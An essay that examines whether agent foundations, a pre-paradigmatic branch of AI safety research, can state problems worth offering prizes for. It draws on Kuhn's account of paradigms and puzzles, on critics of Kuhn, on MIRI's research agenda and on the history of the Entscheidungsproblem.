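# Whether a Pre-Paradigmatic Field Can State Problems Worth Putting Prizes On: The Case of Agent Foundations

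## The argument against problem lists and prizes in agent foundations

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that seeks precise, mostly mathematical accounts of agents, goals, reasoning and self-reference. Its researchers worry about AI systems far more capable than today's and doubt that anyone can make such systems safe while words like "agent" and "goal" stay as vague as they are in ordinary speech. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair, who began independent work in the field in 2022, compares the hoped-for result with Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about how bodies move, and with the Church–Turing thesis, which did something similar for computation. Nobody yet has a comparable account of agents.

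One of Altair's questions is what optimisation is. Intuitively, a system optimises when something steers its state into a small region of all the states it could be in. But a ball that rolls to the bottom of a hill also ends up in a small region, and so does water that a cap keeps in a bottle. Altair wants a formal definition that classifies these cases satisfactorily, along with evolution and human beings. Another question, from decision theory (the study of what makes one choice better than another), is what it means to talk about what *would* happen if an agent did something it isn't going to do.

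### Agents and expected utility

An agent is, roughly, anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Decision theorists represent the goals with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent doesn't know which outcome an action will bring, it calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding up the products.

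Suppose a delivery robot assigns a utility of 10 to arriving on time, 7 to arriving late and 0 to never arriving. The short road gets it there on time with probability 0.8, and otherwise a flood strands it, so the short road's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The long road always makes it late, so its expected utility is 7. A robot that maximises expected utility takes the short road. If the chance of a flood rises to 0.4, the short road's expected utility falls to 6, and the robot takes the long road.

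Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that this recipe does not fully specify which actions the robot "could" take or what "would happen" under each. If the robot runs a deterministic program, it will take exactly one road. Working out the value of the other road requires describing a world in which the same program takes the road it does not actually take.

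The trouble shows up when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. With typical payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the copy's move is held fixed, defecting always gives a higher payoff (5 against 3, or 1 against 0). But the copy runs the same program, so the two moves always match, and the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that reasoning which holds the copy's move fixed picks the wrong action, and they want a theory of counterfactuals that respects the logical connection between the two programs. It is unclear which opponents this connection covers. They raise the cases of an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language and one that does the same thing only 98% of the time. Plenty of philosophers would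 still defend defecting against the exact copy, so even the simplest case is in dispute.

Disagreement at this level is a large part of why people in the field call it pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki entry from the agent foundations research group Dovetail, explains the term as the absence of generally agreed concepts, theories and methods. Altair writes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that researchers aren't totally sure which phenomenon they are trying to understand and are still working out which mathematical objects suit it. Much of the work is therefore deconfusion, which means replacing muddled concepts with ones that let researchers ask clear questions.

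### What lists and prizes are for

The best-known problem list in the field is the one that Soares and Fallenstein wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, which announced it in December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The agenda covers six topics:

- realistic world-models, for agents that are themselves part of the world they model;
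- decision theory;
- logical uncertainty, or how to reason about facts that one could in principle deduce but hasn't;
- Vingean reflection, or how to reason about agents smarter than oneself;
- corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to accept correction, modification and shutdown by those responsible for it;
- value learning.

Across these topics, Soares and Fallenstein list fourteen items labeled "Technical problem" and one they call philosophical. They looked for topics that were immediately tractable, that few others were studying, that would help with safety in particular rather than intelligence in general, and that could not safely be left to AI systems to solve. On the page for *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI says it hopes the open problems will guide researchers who want to start early work. With such a list, a newcomer can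 see what insiders consider worth doing without first spending years talking with them.

A prize adds money and some prestige to that guidance. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that designs prizes and has reviewed the research on them, recommends prizes especially where a sponsor can define a clear goal but doesn't know how to reach it. The sponsor doesn't have to guess who is most capable or how they should proceed, and pays only for results.

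Prizes differ in how much the sponsor specifies in advance. A target prize, or bounty, rewards the solution of a problem that the sponsor names beforehand. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, mention the RSA Factoring Challenge, which offered $250,000 to the first team to factor a particular 2048-bit number. The sponsor can check an answer by multiplying the factors together. In an open contest, the sponsor announces a theme and judges rank the entries. Google ran something like this in 2002, for a program that "does something interesting" with a library of web pages, and the winner built a way to limit searches by geographic area. A retroactive prize, such as a Nobel Prize, rewards work already done, with no question fixed beforehand. In a small recent example, *announcing the corrigibility research fund* (2026) promises at least $100,000 for excellent corrigibility research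 done during 2026, with no application.

### The argument

The case against using lists and prizes in agent foundations has three premises:

1. Agent foundations is pre-paradigmatic.
2. In a pre-paradigmatic field, the main contribution is finding the right question.
3. Problem lists and prizes reward only answers to questions that somebody fixed beforehand.

If all three claims hold, problem lists and prizes miss the field's main contribution. They may also draw effort away from it, because a researcher who could have spent the year clarifying a muddled concept can now work on a defined problem for prize money instead.

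Agent foundations researchers themselves say that their field lacks a paradigm. Soares and Fallenstein use chess to illustrate the importance of finding questions. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, since each step of a machine follows necessarily from the last and a chess move does not. Soares and Fallenstein consider his essay remarkably sophisticated for its time, but Poe lacked a way to pose the problem. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution to chess in terms of trees of possible moves and backtracking through them, and those became the basic concepts of computer chess. *Research Hamming Questions*, a set of questions for researchers to ask about their own field, likewise treats framing as a possible bottleneck in its own right.

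Maurer and Scotchmer make the economic version of the claim about rewards, though not with agent foundations in mind. They separate needs that a sponsor already knows about from "scarce" ideas, which meet needs nobody had articulated until someone thought of the idea. For a known need, a sponsor can post a performance standard and wait for someone to meet it. For a scarce idea, the sponsor can't easily post a standard in advance and has to set the terms of the reward afterwards. A new and better question about agency looks a lot like a scarce idea.

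The claim that lists and prizes reward only answers to fixed questions is too broad. It is true of target prizes, only loosely true of open contests, where the theme narrows what people send in without dictating a question, and false of retroactive prizes. It also doesn't fit every list. Several entries in the MIRI agenda are requests to formulate a question. In Ray Solomonoff's classic account of induction, an agent sits outside its environment, receives one bit at a time and has to predict the next. Under the heading "Naturalized Induction", for instance, Soares and Fallenstein ask what the induction problem formally *is* when the environment contains the agent and computes it. Altair also keeps a collection of problems, but it is loose and changes over time. The argument is strongest against offering a prize for a specific problem whose statement has been fixed.

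It's also unclear whether prizes pull people off better work. Challenge Works reports that, in the historical data, prizes raised activity on the target problem without reducing innovation in other areas. I expect a field with few researchers to be more vulnerable to this diversion than whole industries were, but that is a guess about the effect of the field's size and doesn't follow from the argument's premises.

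### The reply from subproblems

Defenders of lists can accept that the field is confused about its central concepts and still hold that parts of it are clear enough to work on. A problem is well-posed if its terms are defined and competent judges would agree on what counts as a solution. Solving such a problem is progress that outsiders can check. After explaining the field's lack of agreed methods, Dovetail's wiki entry adds that researchers do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm.

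Logical uncertainty offers some evidence. A reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements needs a prior, or starting distribution. Soares and Fallenstein recount that Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable prior in 2013, and that Will Sawin and Abram Demski then showed that no computable procedure can approximate it. Checking such a proof doesn't require a theory of agency, and the result rules out an approach for other researchers. In July 2016, about a year and a half after the agenda came out, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) reported substantial progress on it, including a "major breakthrough" in logical uncertainty.

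That is a good result for a listed topic. But Soares and Fallenstein had also written that it was not yet clear which properties a logical prior should have, or which were possible. Whoever made the breakthrough presumably had to decide which properties to aim for as well as how to achieve them, so the progress on the list probably included some work on finding the right question.

### Three tests for a prize-worthy problem

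One can ask whether each problem is ready for a prize, rather than whether the whole field is. A problem merits a prize if competent judges would recognise a solution, a solution would serve the field's aims, and a reward would draw useful effort.

Judges can sometimes recognise a solution without understanding the subject. Maurer and Scotchmer describe how France offered a prize in 1795 for a way to preserve food for its armies and navy, and how Nicolas Appert won it in 1810 by heating food in sealed bottles. Nobody then understood what made food spoil, but a judge could open a bottle and see whether the food had kept. Agent foundations often has no comparable test. If someone submits a definition of optimisation, the judges can check it against the examples of the ball and the bottle cap, but they may disagree about the right verdict on the ball. Problems that call for a proof or a counterexample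 are much easier to judge.

A problem can be worthless even if a solution would be easy to recognise. Suppose a sponsor wants AI systems that get things done without large side effects. The sponsor models a warehouse as a grid of a hundred squares, each either empty or holding a crate, and defines a robot's "impact" as the number of squares whose contents differ between the start and the end. The prize goes to the first program that provably moves any chosen crate to any chosen empty square with the least possible impact. If the robot can get through and put back whatever it moved on the way, the minimum is two, because one square loses a crate and another gains one. Any competent judge could check the proof. But a crate left in front of the fire exit counts the same as one left against a wall, and people's responses to the robot don't count at all. The sponsor hasn't worked out what makes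 a side effect large, which was the hard part, so a winning program would teach the sponsor nothing new about safe AI.

Sponsors in other fields have found ways to guard against this. In 1992 a group of electric utilities offered $30 million for a more efficient refrigerator. Williams explains in *Innovation inducement prizes* that Whirlpool won on the technical specification, but most of the money depended on selling 250,000 units by 1997, which in effect let buyers judge whether the solution mattered. Whirlpool fell short and never got the prize.

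Agent foundations has no measure of success like sales figures, and its researchers disagree about what could serve as one. An anonymous commenter under Altair's *Agent foundations* argues that only experiments can show whether an elegant model captures anything that matters, and notes that theories can already be tested on existing AI models and humans. The commenter gives the example of a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The proof can be correct even if the constants are so large that nobody can use the algorithm. Altair doesn't see how experiments would help at this stage, and thinks people instead need to understand the information they already have. If researchers can't agree on how to tell which models matter, they will have trouble agreeing on which solutions deserve prizes.

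Whether a prize draws useful effort depends partly on what entrants would have to spend. Maurer and Scotchmer imagine a $100 prize and two possible entrants, one who would spend $70 on the attempt and one who would spend $60. If both entered with equal chances, each would expect to win $50 and so lose money. Only one will therefore enter, and nothing ensures that it is the cheaper one. If each would instead spend $40, both enter, spending $80 in total where $40 might have been enough. Competing teams also have a reason to keep intermediate findings to themselves, as Challenge Works notes in summarising the economist Brian Wright. Such secrecy seems particularly harmful in a field whose members are still trying to agree on their concepts.

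However, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has reviewed the same literature, finds that prestige is a stronger incentive than money, so even a modest prize might attract people by giving the problem prestige. The evidence is thin either way, because crediting a prize with a discovery requires knowing what would have happened without it, and Williams finds very few studies that establish this. In 1879 the Berlin Academy offered a prize for showing that Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism were correct. Heinrich Hertz showed this, but long after the offer had expired.

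## What Kuhn meant by a puzzle, and whether problems need a paradigm

People who call agent foundations pre-paradigmatic are borrowing from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) recalls a year he spent mostly among social scientists, who disagreed openly about which problems and methods were legitimate. Astronomers, physicists and chemists mostly didn't, yet Kuhn doubted that they had firmer answers to such questions. He came to think that natural scientists avoid these arguments because they share paradigms, meaning achievements that a whole community recognises and from which it takes its model problems and solutions.

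In his chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn names Newton's *Principia* and Lavoisier's *Chemistry* among his examples of paradigms. Each was impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches, and each left its converts plenty of problems to work on, which is what normal science consists of. Newton's theory implied, for instance, that the force between two unit masses a unit distance apart is the same everywhere, but Newton could solve his own problems without knowing how strong it was. Nobody built an apparatus that could measure it for a century after the *Principia*, and physicists have been refining the measurement ever since.

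### What makes a problem a puzzle

Kuhn calls the problems of normal science puzzles, and he takes the comparison with jigsaws and crosswords fairly literally. *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* describes two marks of a puzzle. The first is that people can be sure before they start that it has a solution. Pieces mixed at random from two jigsaw boxes may defeat even the cleverest person, so they can't test anyone's skill, and Kuhn doesn't count them as a puzzle. The second is that rules limit what counts as a solution and how one may get there. A child could scatter jigsaw pieces on a table and make a better picture than the one on the box, but that wouldn't solve the jigsaw, which requires using every piece, face up, and interlocking them without force.

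Scientific puzzles have rules of this kind too. Eighteenth-century scientists who tried to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws kept failing, and some proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances. Kuhn says this would have meant defining a new puzzle rather than solving the old one. The community kept the law, and in 1750 one of its members worked out how to apply it successfully.

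A problem doesn't have to be important to count as a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. He remarks that really pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are "often not puzzles at all", largely because they may have no solution. He even thinks that a paradigm can cut scientists off from socially important problems that can't be stated in its terms. Making very capable AI systems safe is likewise a pressing problem with no guarantee of a solution.

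On Kuhn's account, a paradigm gives a scientific community a way to choose problems that it can assume are solvable. When a scientist fails to solve one, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory.

### Optics before Newton, and the case against prizes

Kuhn's picture of research without a shared paradigm comes mostly from the early study of light and electricity. He writes that no period from remote antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century had a single generally accepted view of light. One group took light to be particles coming off bodies. Another took it to be a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others explained it as an interaction between the medium and something the eye sends out. Each school stressed the observations its own theory explained best, and either patched the theory to cover the rest or left them for later. Since writers on optics couldn't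 take any common ground for granted, they felt they had to rebuild the field from its foundations, and in their books they often responded to rival schools as much as they studied nature.

Kuhn calls these people scientists, and he says that Newton drew on concepts, phenomena and techniques from all of the schools. But he thinks that what they produced together was "something less than science".

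Kuhn's account of puzzles supports a case against prizes in fields without a shared paradigm. To award a target prize, judges have to be able to tell a solution from a failure. In an essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Kuhn argues that puzzle-solving requires shared criteria for doing this, and he thinks that scientists learn such criteria together with the theory and methods of their paradigm. Without a shared paradigm, judges from different schools will disagree about what would solve the problem, and sometimes about whether there is a problem. Nobody can assure the entrants that a solution exists either. A sponsor who offers a prize in such a field is probably paying for an answer to one school's question, judged by that school's criteria.

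Electricity shows how such a prize could go wrong. Some early experimenters measured electrical attraction with ordinary pan balances and found no simple or consistent pattern. Coulomb later succeeded with special apparatus for measuring the force between point charges. He knew to look for that force because electricians had by then come to believe that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. If a sponsor had offered a prize in 1740 for the law of electrical attraction, the question would have been a good one that any electrician could understand. But the entries would probably have been tables of pan-balance readings, because electricians did not yet know which force to measure.

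A problem can merit a prize without being a puzzle, though, and some puzzles, like the warehouse problem with its guaranteed solution and strict rules, don't merit one. Knowing that a solution exists matters a lot to someone deciding whether to spend years looking for it, but much less to a sponsor who pays only if somebody succeeds. Doctors could recognise a cure for cancer if they had one, and the judges of Appert's bottled food could assess it without a theory of spoilage. So the Kuhnian case applies to problems whose solutions people can recognise only by using a theory they don't yet share. "What is optimisation?" is such a problem, but a conjecture that calls for a proof or a counterexample isn't.

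A paradigm also doesn't guarantee that scientists will keep regarding a problem as worth solving. Kuhn (1962) recounts that many scientists who accepted the *Principia* looked for a mechanical explanation of gravity, because the standards of the time didn't allow bodies to attract each other without contact. By the mid-eighteenth century almost everyone had accepted gravity as innate and given up the search. A prize for finding the mechanism of gravity would have looked sensible in 1700 but pointless in 1760, although Einstein later explained gravitational attraction. Sponsors in mature fields therefore also risk choosing a problem that scientists will abandon, even if less often.

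### What Kuhn revised in 1969

Kuhn had doubts about dividing fields into those with and those without a paradigm. In the 1962 preface to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he called this distinction "much too schematic", since something much like a paradigm guides each of the early schools. In a postscript dated 1969, added to the second edition, he went further and said that the members of every scientific community, early schools included, share the sorts of things he had been calling a paradigm. He thought that when a field matures, its members acquire a different kind of paradigm, which lets them identify challenging puzzles, gives them clues to the solutions, and ensures that anyone clever enough will succeed.

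Kuhn also admitted that he had used "paradigm" for too many things, and he distinguished two senses of the word. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything that the members of a community share in their work, including formulas such as Newton's second law, models such as the picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, and values such as accuracy. In the narrow sense, it is a concrete solved problem from which people learn to solve others, and he introduced the word "exemplar" for this. Kindi writes in *Kuhn's Paradigms* that Kuhn later regretted letting the word "paradigm" spread from models to "the whole bloody tradition".

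Exemplars matter because people can't apply a law just by knowing its words. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly and still couldn't do the exercises at the end, until they saw that one of them was like a problem they had already solved. Kuhn thinks that scientists work in the same way:

- Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he learned to see this as similar to a pendulum whose whole weight sits at one point.
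- Huygens then worked out how a real, extended pendulum swings by imagining it as many of Galileo's point pendulums joined together, with bonds that one could release in mid-swing.
- Daniel Bernoulli found the speed of water flowing out of a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum. He compared how far the water's centre of gravity sinks with how high the particles would rise if each then moved upward on its own.

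In his revision, Kuhn keeps the claim that matters most for prizes, which is that normal puzzle-solving becomes possible only once a field has the mature kind of paradigm. A young field therefore can't expect a steady supply of puzzles. But a prize needs only one problem with one agreed test, and the revision makes it easier to see how a young field could have that, because members of the same school share standards. Kuhn expects scientific communities to have perhaps a hundred members, sometimes far fewer, and he allows for revolutions in communities of under twenty-five, so a small research group with its own style of work isn't too small to count as a community.

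Members of a community don't need to agree on everything. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed, but they all worked with constant proportions and combining weights. Agent foundations researchers could disagree about what an agent is and still accept Sawin and Demski's impossibility proof.

If one school judges the prize by its own standards, other schools still have no particular reason to want the answer. And if exemplars are what hold a field together, much of a solution's value also depends on whether other people can model their own solutions on it, as Bernoulli did with Huygens's, and judges can't check that when they make the award.

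### What Kuhn's critics would say about the premise

Lakatos and Musgrave's volume grew out of a colloquium on Kuhn's work. Karl Popper and Margaret Masterman both joined the discussion there, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. Neither they nor the later philosophers Larry Laudan and Thomas Nickles were writing about agent foundations, so saying what each would think of the premise that the field is pre-paradigmatic takes some guesswork.

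Masterman, who worked in the computer sciences and admired Kuhn, would want to know what sort of pre-paradigmatic field agent foundations is. She counted at least twenty-one senses of "paradigm" in his book, and in her essay for Lakatos and Musgrave she complains that he failed to distinguish two situations. In non-paradigm science, people collect whatever facts are easy to get, every researcher starts again from the beginning, and the work is hard to distinguish from philosophy. In multiple-paradigm science, there are too many paradigms. Each has a technique that lets people solve puzzles and make real progress, but only within a narrow and rather trivial version of the field. These versions conflict, so the arguments over fundamentals continue and the field as a whole doesn't advance. Masterman thought that the psychological, social and information sciences of her day were in this second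 state.

Agent foundations seems to contain some of both. Logical uncertainty has definitions, proofs and at least one impossibility result, while people who ask what optimisation is are still discussing simple examples such as a ball on a hill. Where researchers have a working technique, a sponsor can probably find well-posed problems, but they may be too narrow to matter. Masterman thinks that a new science starts with a trick that works and a genuine insight that the trick applies to the field. If people copy each other's use of the trick without checking for the insight, they get a premature normal science that looks productive until it collapses. A large prize for a precisely stated problem could easily encourage such copying.

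Popper would probably accept the premise but deny that it matters much. Kuhn quotes him as holding that "science starts only with problems", which arise when our theories disappoint us. Popper points out that at least three theories of matter have competed since antiquity, and that their supporters had constant and fruitful discussions although no theory won. Even descriptive botany, one of the least revolutionary sciences he can think of, keeps producing genuine problems. Popper thinks that Kuhn's normal scientist was indoctrinated by his teachers and that we should feel sorry for him. On this view, agent foundations can have good problems before everyone agrees on a framework.

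But Popper also gives the other side some support. He quotes a preface he wrote in 1934, which says that a physicist can go straight to the heart of a problem because a structure of doctrines and a generally accepted problem-situation already exist. He adds that the philosopher is in a different position. Researchers who have to argue about whether to cooperate with an exact copy of themselves look more like the philosopher.

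In his reply to Popper, Kuhn uses astrology to give a useful test of whether a field has puzzles. Astrologers made predictions that failed, and they knew it. But a horoscope could fail for many reasons, such as inaccurate star tables or an unrecorded moment of birth. No astrologer could use the failure to improve the theory. An astronomer whose prediction failed could recheck old observations, make new ones or adjust the model of the planet's orbit. Kuhn concludes that astrologers had rules to apply but no puzzles to solve.

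We can ask of any listed problem whether a failed attempt would show people what to try next. Failure did this to some extent in logical uncertainty, where Sawin and Demski's proof let researchers stop trying to approximate one particular prior. When a definition of optimisation gives a strange result for the ball, it's much less clear whether to change the definition or the intuition about the ball.

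Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), treats conceptual problems as scientific problems in their own right. A theory has a conceptual problem if, for example, it contradicts itself, its basic concepts are vague, or it conflicts with something we have good reason to believe. Solving the problem counts as progress even if it leads to no new predictions. Laudan also thought that rival research traditions usually exist side by side, so he wouldn't have found the lack of a single paradigm unusual. He would presumably regard deconfusion as ordinary problem-solving. His view is a good reason to include conceptual confusions in a list of problems, but it doesn't help a prize judge much, because the judge still has to decide when a concept is no longer vague.

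Nickles's account of problems fits prizes best. In *What Is a Problem That We May Solve It?* (1981), he describes a problem as a set of constraints on the solution, plus the demand to find something that satisfies them. On this account, a problem can be more or less definite. A definition of optimisation should presumably include what people do when they pursue goals and exclude a cap keeping water in a bottle, and it should classify the ball in a defensible way. Someone who persuades the field to adopt one more constraint has improved the problem without solving it, and people can agree on constraints without sharing much else.

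This means a sponsor can ask about one problem instead of the whole field, and check whether the constraints people agree on are enough to exclude worthless solutions. The warehouse sponsor's constraints were clear, but they still allowed a solution that put a crate in front of the fire exit.

### Whether stating a problem can create a paradigm

Popper and Nickles allow that a field can have good problems without a paradigm. In *Open Problems Create Paradigms*, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, also suggests that stating good problems can create a paradigm. He uses "open problems" loosely, to include research agendas, project proposals and challenges. A good one defines a problem, explains why it's valuable and hard, and gives newcomers somewhere to start. It also creates a status reward, because once everybody knows a problem is important and difficult, whoever solves it gets the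 credit (though status will tend to favour problems that are easy to explain). Together, these give a field common problems and common standards for solving them. Wentworth predicts that someone with good problems, good writing skills and a wide enough audience could start a field from scratch.

He admits that defining a problem is hard. His standard is that anyone who understands the problem's statement should be able to recognise a solution. He takes embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and imagines asking fifty researchers whether some proposal solves it. He doubts that they would all agree, although he thinks a series of posts on the subject brought the field a lot closer. This is a good practical test of whether a problem is well-posed. But it also raises a difficulty for his thesis, because fifty researchers who would agree about a solution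 already share a good deal. It's hard to say whether they came to agree because of the problem or had to agree before they could state it.

Wentworth developed the model with Ruby, who had been working on how the online forum LessWrong could speed up research. Ruby thinks Wentworth makes it sound a bit too easy. LessWrong had a feature for posting open questions, and Ruby had hoped full-time researchers would use it to hand parts of their work to willing strangers, but they didn't. He thinks this was mostly because context is hard to convey. A researcher may have to explain a large part of a project to show why a question is interesting and what sort of answer would help, and the person answering may need months or years of study.

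Ruby therefore prefers research agendas that belong to a few committed people and include both questions and a method for answering them. He thinks a paradigm needs questions deep enough to keep people busy for a while. Following Kuhn, he also thinks it needs an achievement striking enough that others stop what they're doing and copy it.

The failure of one feature on one website is modest evidence against bare lists of questions. A prize announcement would face the same problem, since offering money doesn't give readers the context. Another commenter under the post, whose research consists largely of finding and formulating open problems, reports that it is hard to get anyone to care about a new one unless the person stating it already has status. If that's typical, much of the effect that Wentworth credits to the statement of a problem comes from the reputation of the person stating it.

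A different commenter corrects the thesis, arguing that paradigms come from solving open problems rather than from stating them. On this view, a problem stays open because people can't solve it with their existing concepts and methods. A solution therefore has to use new ones, which become the paradigm if the community accepts the solution. A good statement can prepare for this by getting people to agree that the problem matters and on how they would verify an answer. Even a solution may fail to create a paradigm if people can't apply its techniques to other problems, and the commenter has the impression that this happened with logical induction, an answer to an important problem in logical uncertainty.

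Kuhn's history of electricity supports the correction. Some early electricians considered electricity a fluid, and several of them thought of bottling it. In 1745 and 1746 two investigators independently invented the Leyden jar, which stores electric charge. Franklin set out to explain the jar, and in *The Route to Normal Science* Kuhn calls Franklin's success the most effective of the arguments that made his theory a paradigm. Kuhn also writes that paradigms win by solving a few problems that practitioners already recognise as acute. People without a shared paradigm can therefore agree that a problem is acute, although the Kuhnian case against prizes made this seem doubtful. A prize for explaining the Leyden jar might have worked well in 1746, but nobody could have thought of offering it until people with a particular theory of electricity had built the jar.

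One explanation, from a comment under *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, is that it's much easier for a group to agree that something doesn't work than to agree on what it fundamentally is. Once someone makes it work, everyone has to admit it, whatever they think of that person's concepts. Agent foundations has few problems like this, because there is usually no device that either works or doesn't. The commenter also allows for cases like the Church–Turing thesis, where the agreed problem is that everyone is confused and a new idea clears up everyone's confusion at once. The commenter thinks such cases are uncommon because people's basic concepts can differ so much.

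### The Entscheidungsproblem

The problem behind that example is probably the best precedent for a field like agent foundations. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would take any formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", and determine in a finite number of steps whether it is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. This is the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". Nobody had defined what a procedure was. Alex Altair, who wants a definition of optimisation, discusses this episode with Elizabeth in a dialogue about how paradigms form. He recounts that mathematicians all agreed that there were calculations one could sit down and do, and spent a while proposing formal definitions of them.

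The missing definition would have mattered little if the answer had been yes, because someone would have written down a procedure and logicians could have recognized it as one. They already had truth tables for the simplest part of logic. To test a formula made of three basic statements, one tries all eight combinations of true and false, and the formula is valid if it comes out true every time. But proving that no procedure exists requires a definition, because the proof must cover every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of.

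Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a definition in 1936, and each proved that the answer was no. Turing began with a person calculating on paper. At each step the person looks at a limited number of symbols and follows a fixed rule to write something, move along the paper and enter one of a finite number of states of mind. A Turing machine is an idealised device that does the same.

Turing then showed that no machine of this kind can answer certain questions about such machines. In a modern version of the argument, we suppose that a program D can always determine whether a given program eventually halts on a given input. Someone could then write a program C that takes the text of a program and uses D to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. C then does the opposite, running forever if D's answer is yes and halting if it is no. So when C is given its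 own text, it halts exactly when D's answer is that it doesn't. D is therefore wrong about C, which means no program like D can exist.

Turing linked this to logic by showing how to write, for any machine, a formula that is valid exactly when the machine ever prints a certain symbol. A procedure for deciding validity would therefore also decide whether the machine ever prints that symbol, and no machine can decide that in general.

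A prize offered in 1928 for the Entscheidungsproblem would have been money well spent. The sponsor would have fixed the question before its central concept was defined, and would have paid for the work that defined it. A prize for a fixed problem can therefore reward new concepts as well as answers, but much depends on the wording. A prize for a decision procedure would never have been paid, because none exists. If the prize had been for settling the question either way, the judges would have had to decide, without any possible proof, whether a proposed definition captured what they had meant by a procedure. Kurt Gödel, an obvious choice of judge, found Church's approach to the definition unsatisfactory and was convinced by Turing's analysis instead, so with Gödel on the panel, Church might well have been denied the prize even though his answer was correct.

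The judges would at least have had plenty of evidence to use. Mathematicians agreed on what a proof was and on a huge number of examples of calculations, such as long multiplication and Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Within a few years they had also proved that the rival definitions covered either the same calculations as Turing's or only some of them.

Agent foundations has proofs, but its researchers may not agree about cases as simple as a ball on a hill, and nobody has shown that independent attempts to define an agent converge. A missing definition doesn't necessarily make a problem unfit for a prize, but the precedent is much weaker when people also disagree about the examples.

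### Whether mathematics has paradigms

Altair isn't sure what a paradigm would be in a field that resembles mathematics more than science. If a paradigm is a set of methods that people agree will solve problems, then areas of mathematics can have one. But scientists can also test a theory's predictions, while mathematicians who propose a definition of "procedure" have nothing comparable to check it against. Elizabeth thinks of a paradigm as a single solution to problems that had seemed unrelated, as when Newton explained both a falling apple and the moon's orbit. Altair finds this a plausible description of how a field gets its first paradigm, as opposed to how it replaces an old one.

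Kuhn dates the first firm paradigms in mathematics to prehistory, and says that by the Hellenistic period mathematicians had stopped debating fundamentals and turned to solving puzzles. His narrow sense of "paradigm" fits mathematics especially well, since people learn it largely by working through solved problems. He also describes a case in physics that resembles the acceptance of Turing's definition. To accept Ohm's law, which relates current, voltage and resistance, physicists had to redefine "current" and "resistance", because the law was false in the old senses. Kuhn thinks this is why they resisted it so strongly. Such formulas work partly as laws and partly as definitions, so even physicists can't always settle a dispute over one by measuring.

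Mathematicians, then, mainly share a standard for whether a conclusion follows from given definitions. Agent foundations researchers can use that standard from the start, and it's enough for judging a proof, but they can't use it to check whether the definitions describe real agents. Altair expects that if the field ever gets a paradigm, someone will publish a framework and everyone who reads it will agree to work with it, which is roughly how he thinks Turing machines and Claude Shannon's theory of information caught on. He also concedes that people can feel that their confusion has lifted when their beliefs make no sense. Shannon offered some protection against that by deriving his measure of information from axioms that people found intuitive, then proving theorems that would clearly help engineers build communication systems. When Elizabeth asked whether agent foundations had reached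 the point of reducing anyone's confusion, Altair said it hadn't.

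## Finding the right question as the main contribution

The second premise of the argument against prizes is that the main contribution in a pre-paradigmatic field is finding the right question. Agent foundations researchers often describe their work as becoming less confused, which is their version of this premise. If the field hasn't yet reduced anyone's confusion, as Altair concedes, then most of that work still lies ahead.

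Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, explains that MIRI uses "deconfusion" to mean becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor and others later supplied better concepts, and someone who understands them no longer asks what the ten-year-old asked. Two collections have the same size if their members pair off exactly. Eight extra objects can pair off with the numbers 1 to 8, and each old number n with n + 8, so adding eight objects to an infinite list doesn't change its size. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer, because removing every number above 8 leaves eight numbers,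 while removing the even numbers leaves infinitely many.

Soares writes that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that nobody can yet precisely name the problem of aligning AI with human aims. People don't worry that a chess program will take over the world, however fast its computer, because it reasons only about a chessboard. Some dangers seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world, but Soares can't say what reasoning about the real world means. It can't require a correct physical description of the universe, because ancient humans reasoned about the world without one. He suspects that his own questions about this are confused.

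John Wentworth goes further in *The Plan*, an outline of his research priorities. He expects nearly all the gains in alignment research to come from becoming less confused about agency, by which he means finding the right frame. Engineers who launch a satellite know which subproblems matter, which approximations work and what they can ignore. He thinks nobody knows these things about agency, or even which questions are most important to ask. Anyone can make up an answer to whether an *E. coli* bacterium has goals or a model of the world, but he doubts that today's answers would carry over to other kinds of agent. Altair is in much the same position, as he is still working out which mathematical objects to study.

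### The five-and-ten problem

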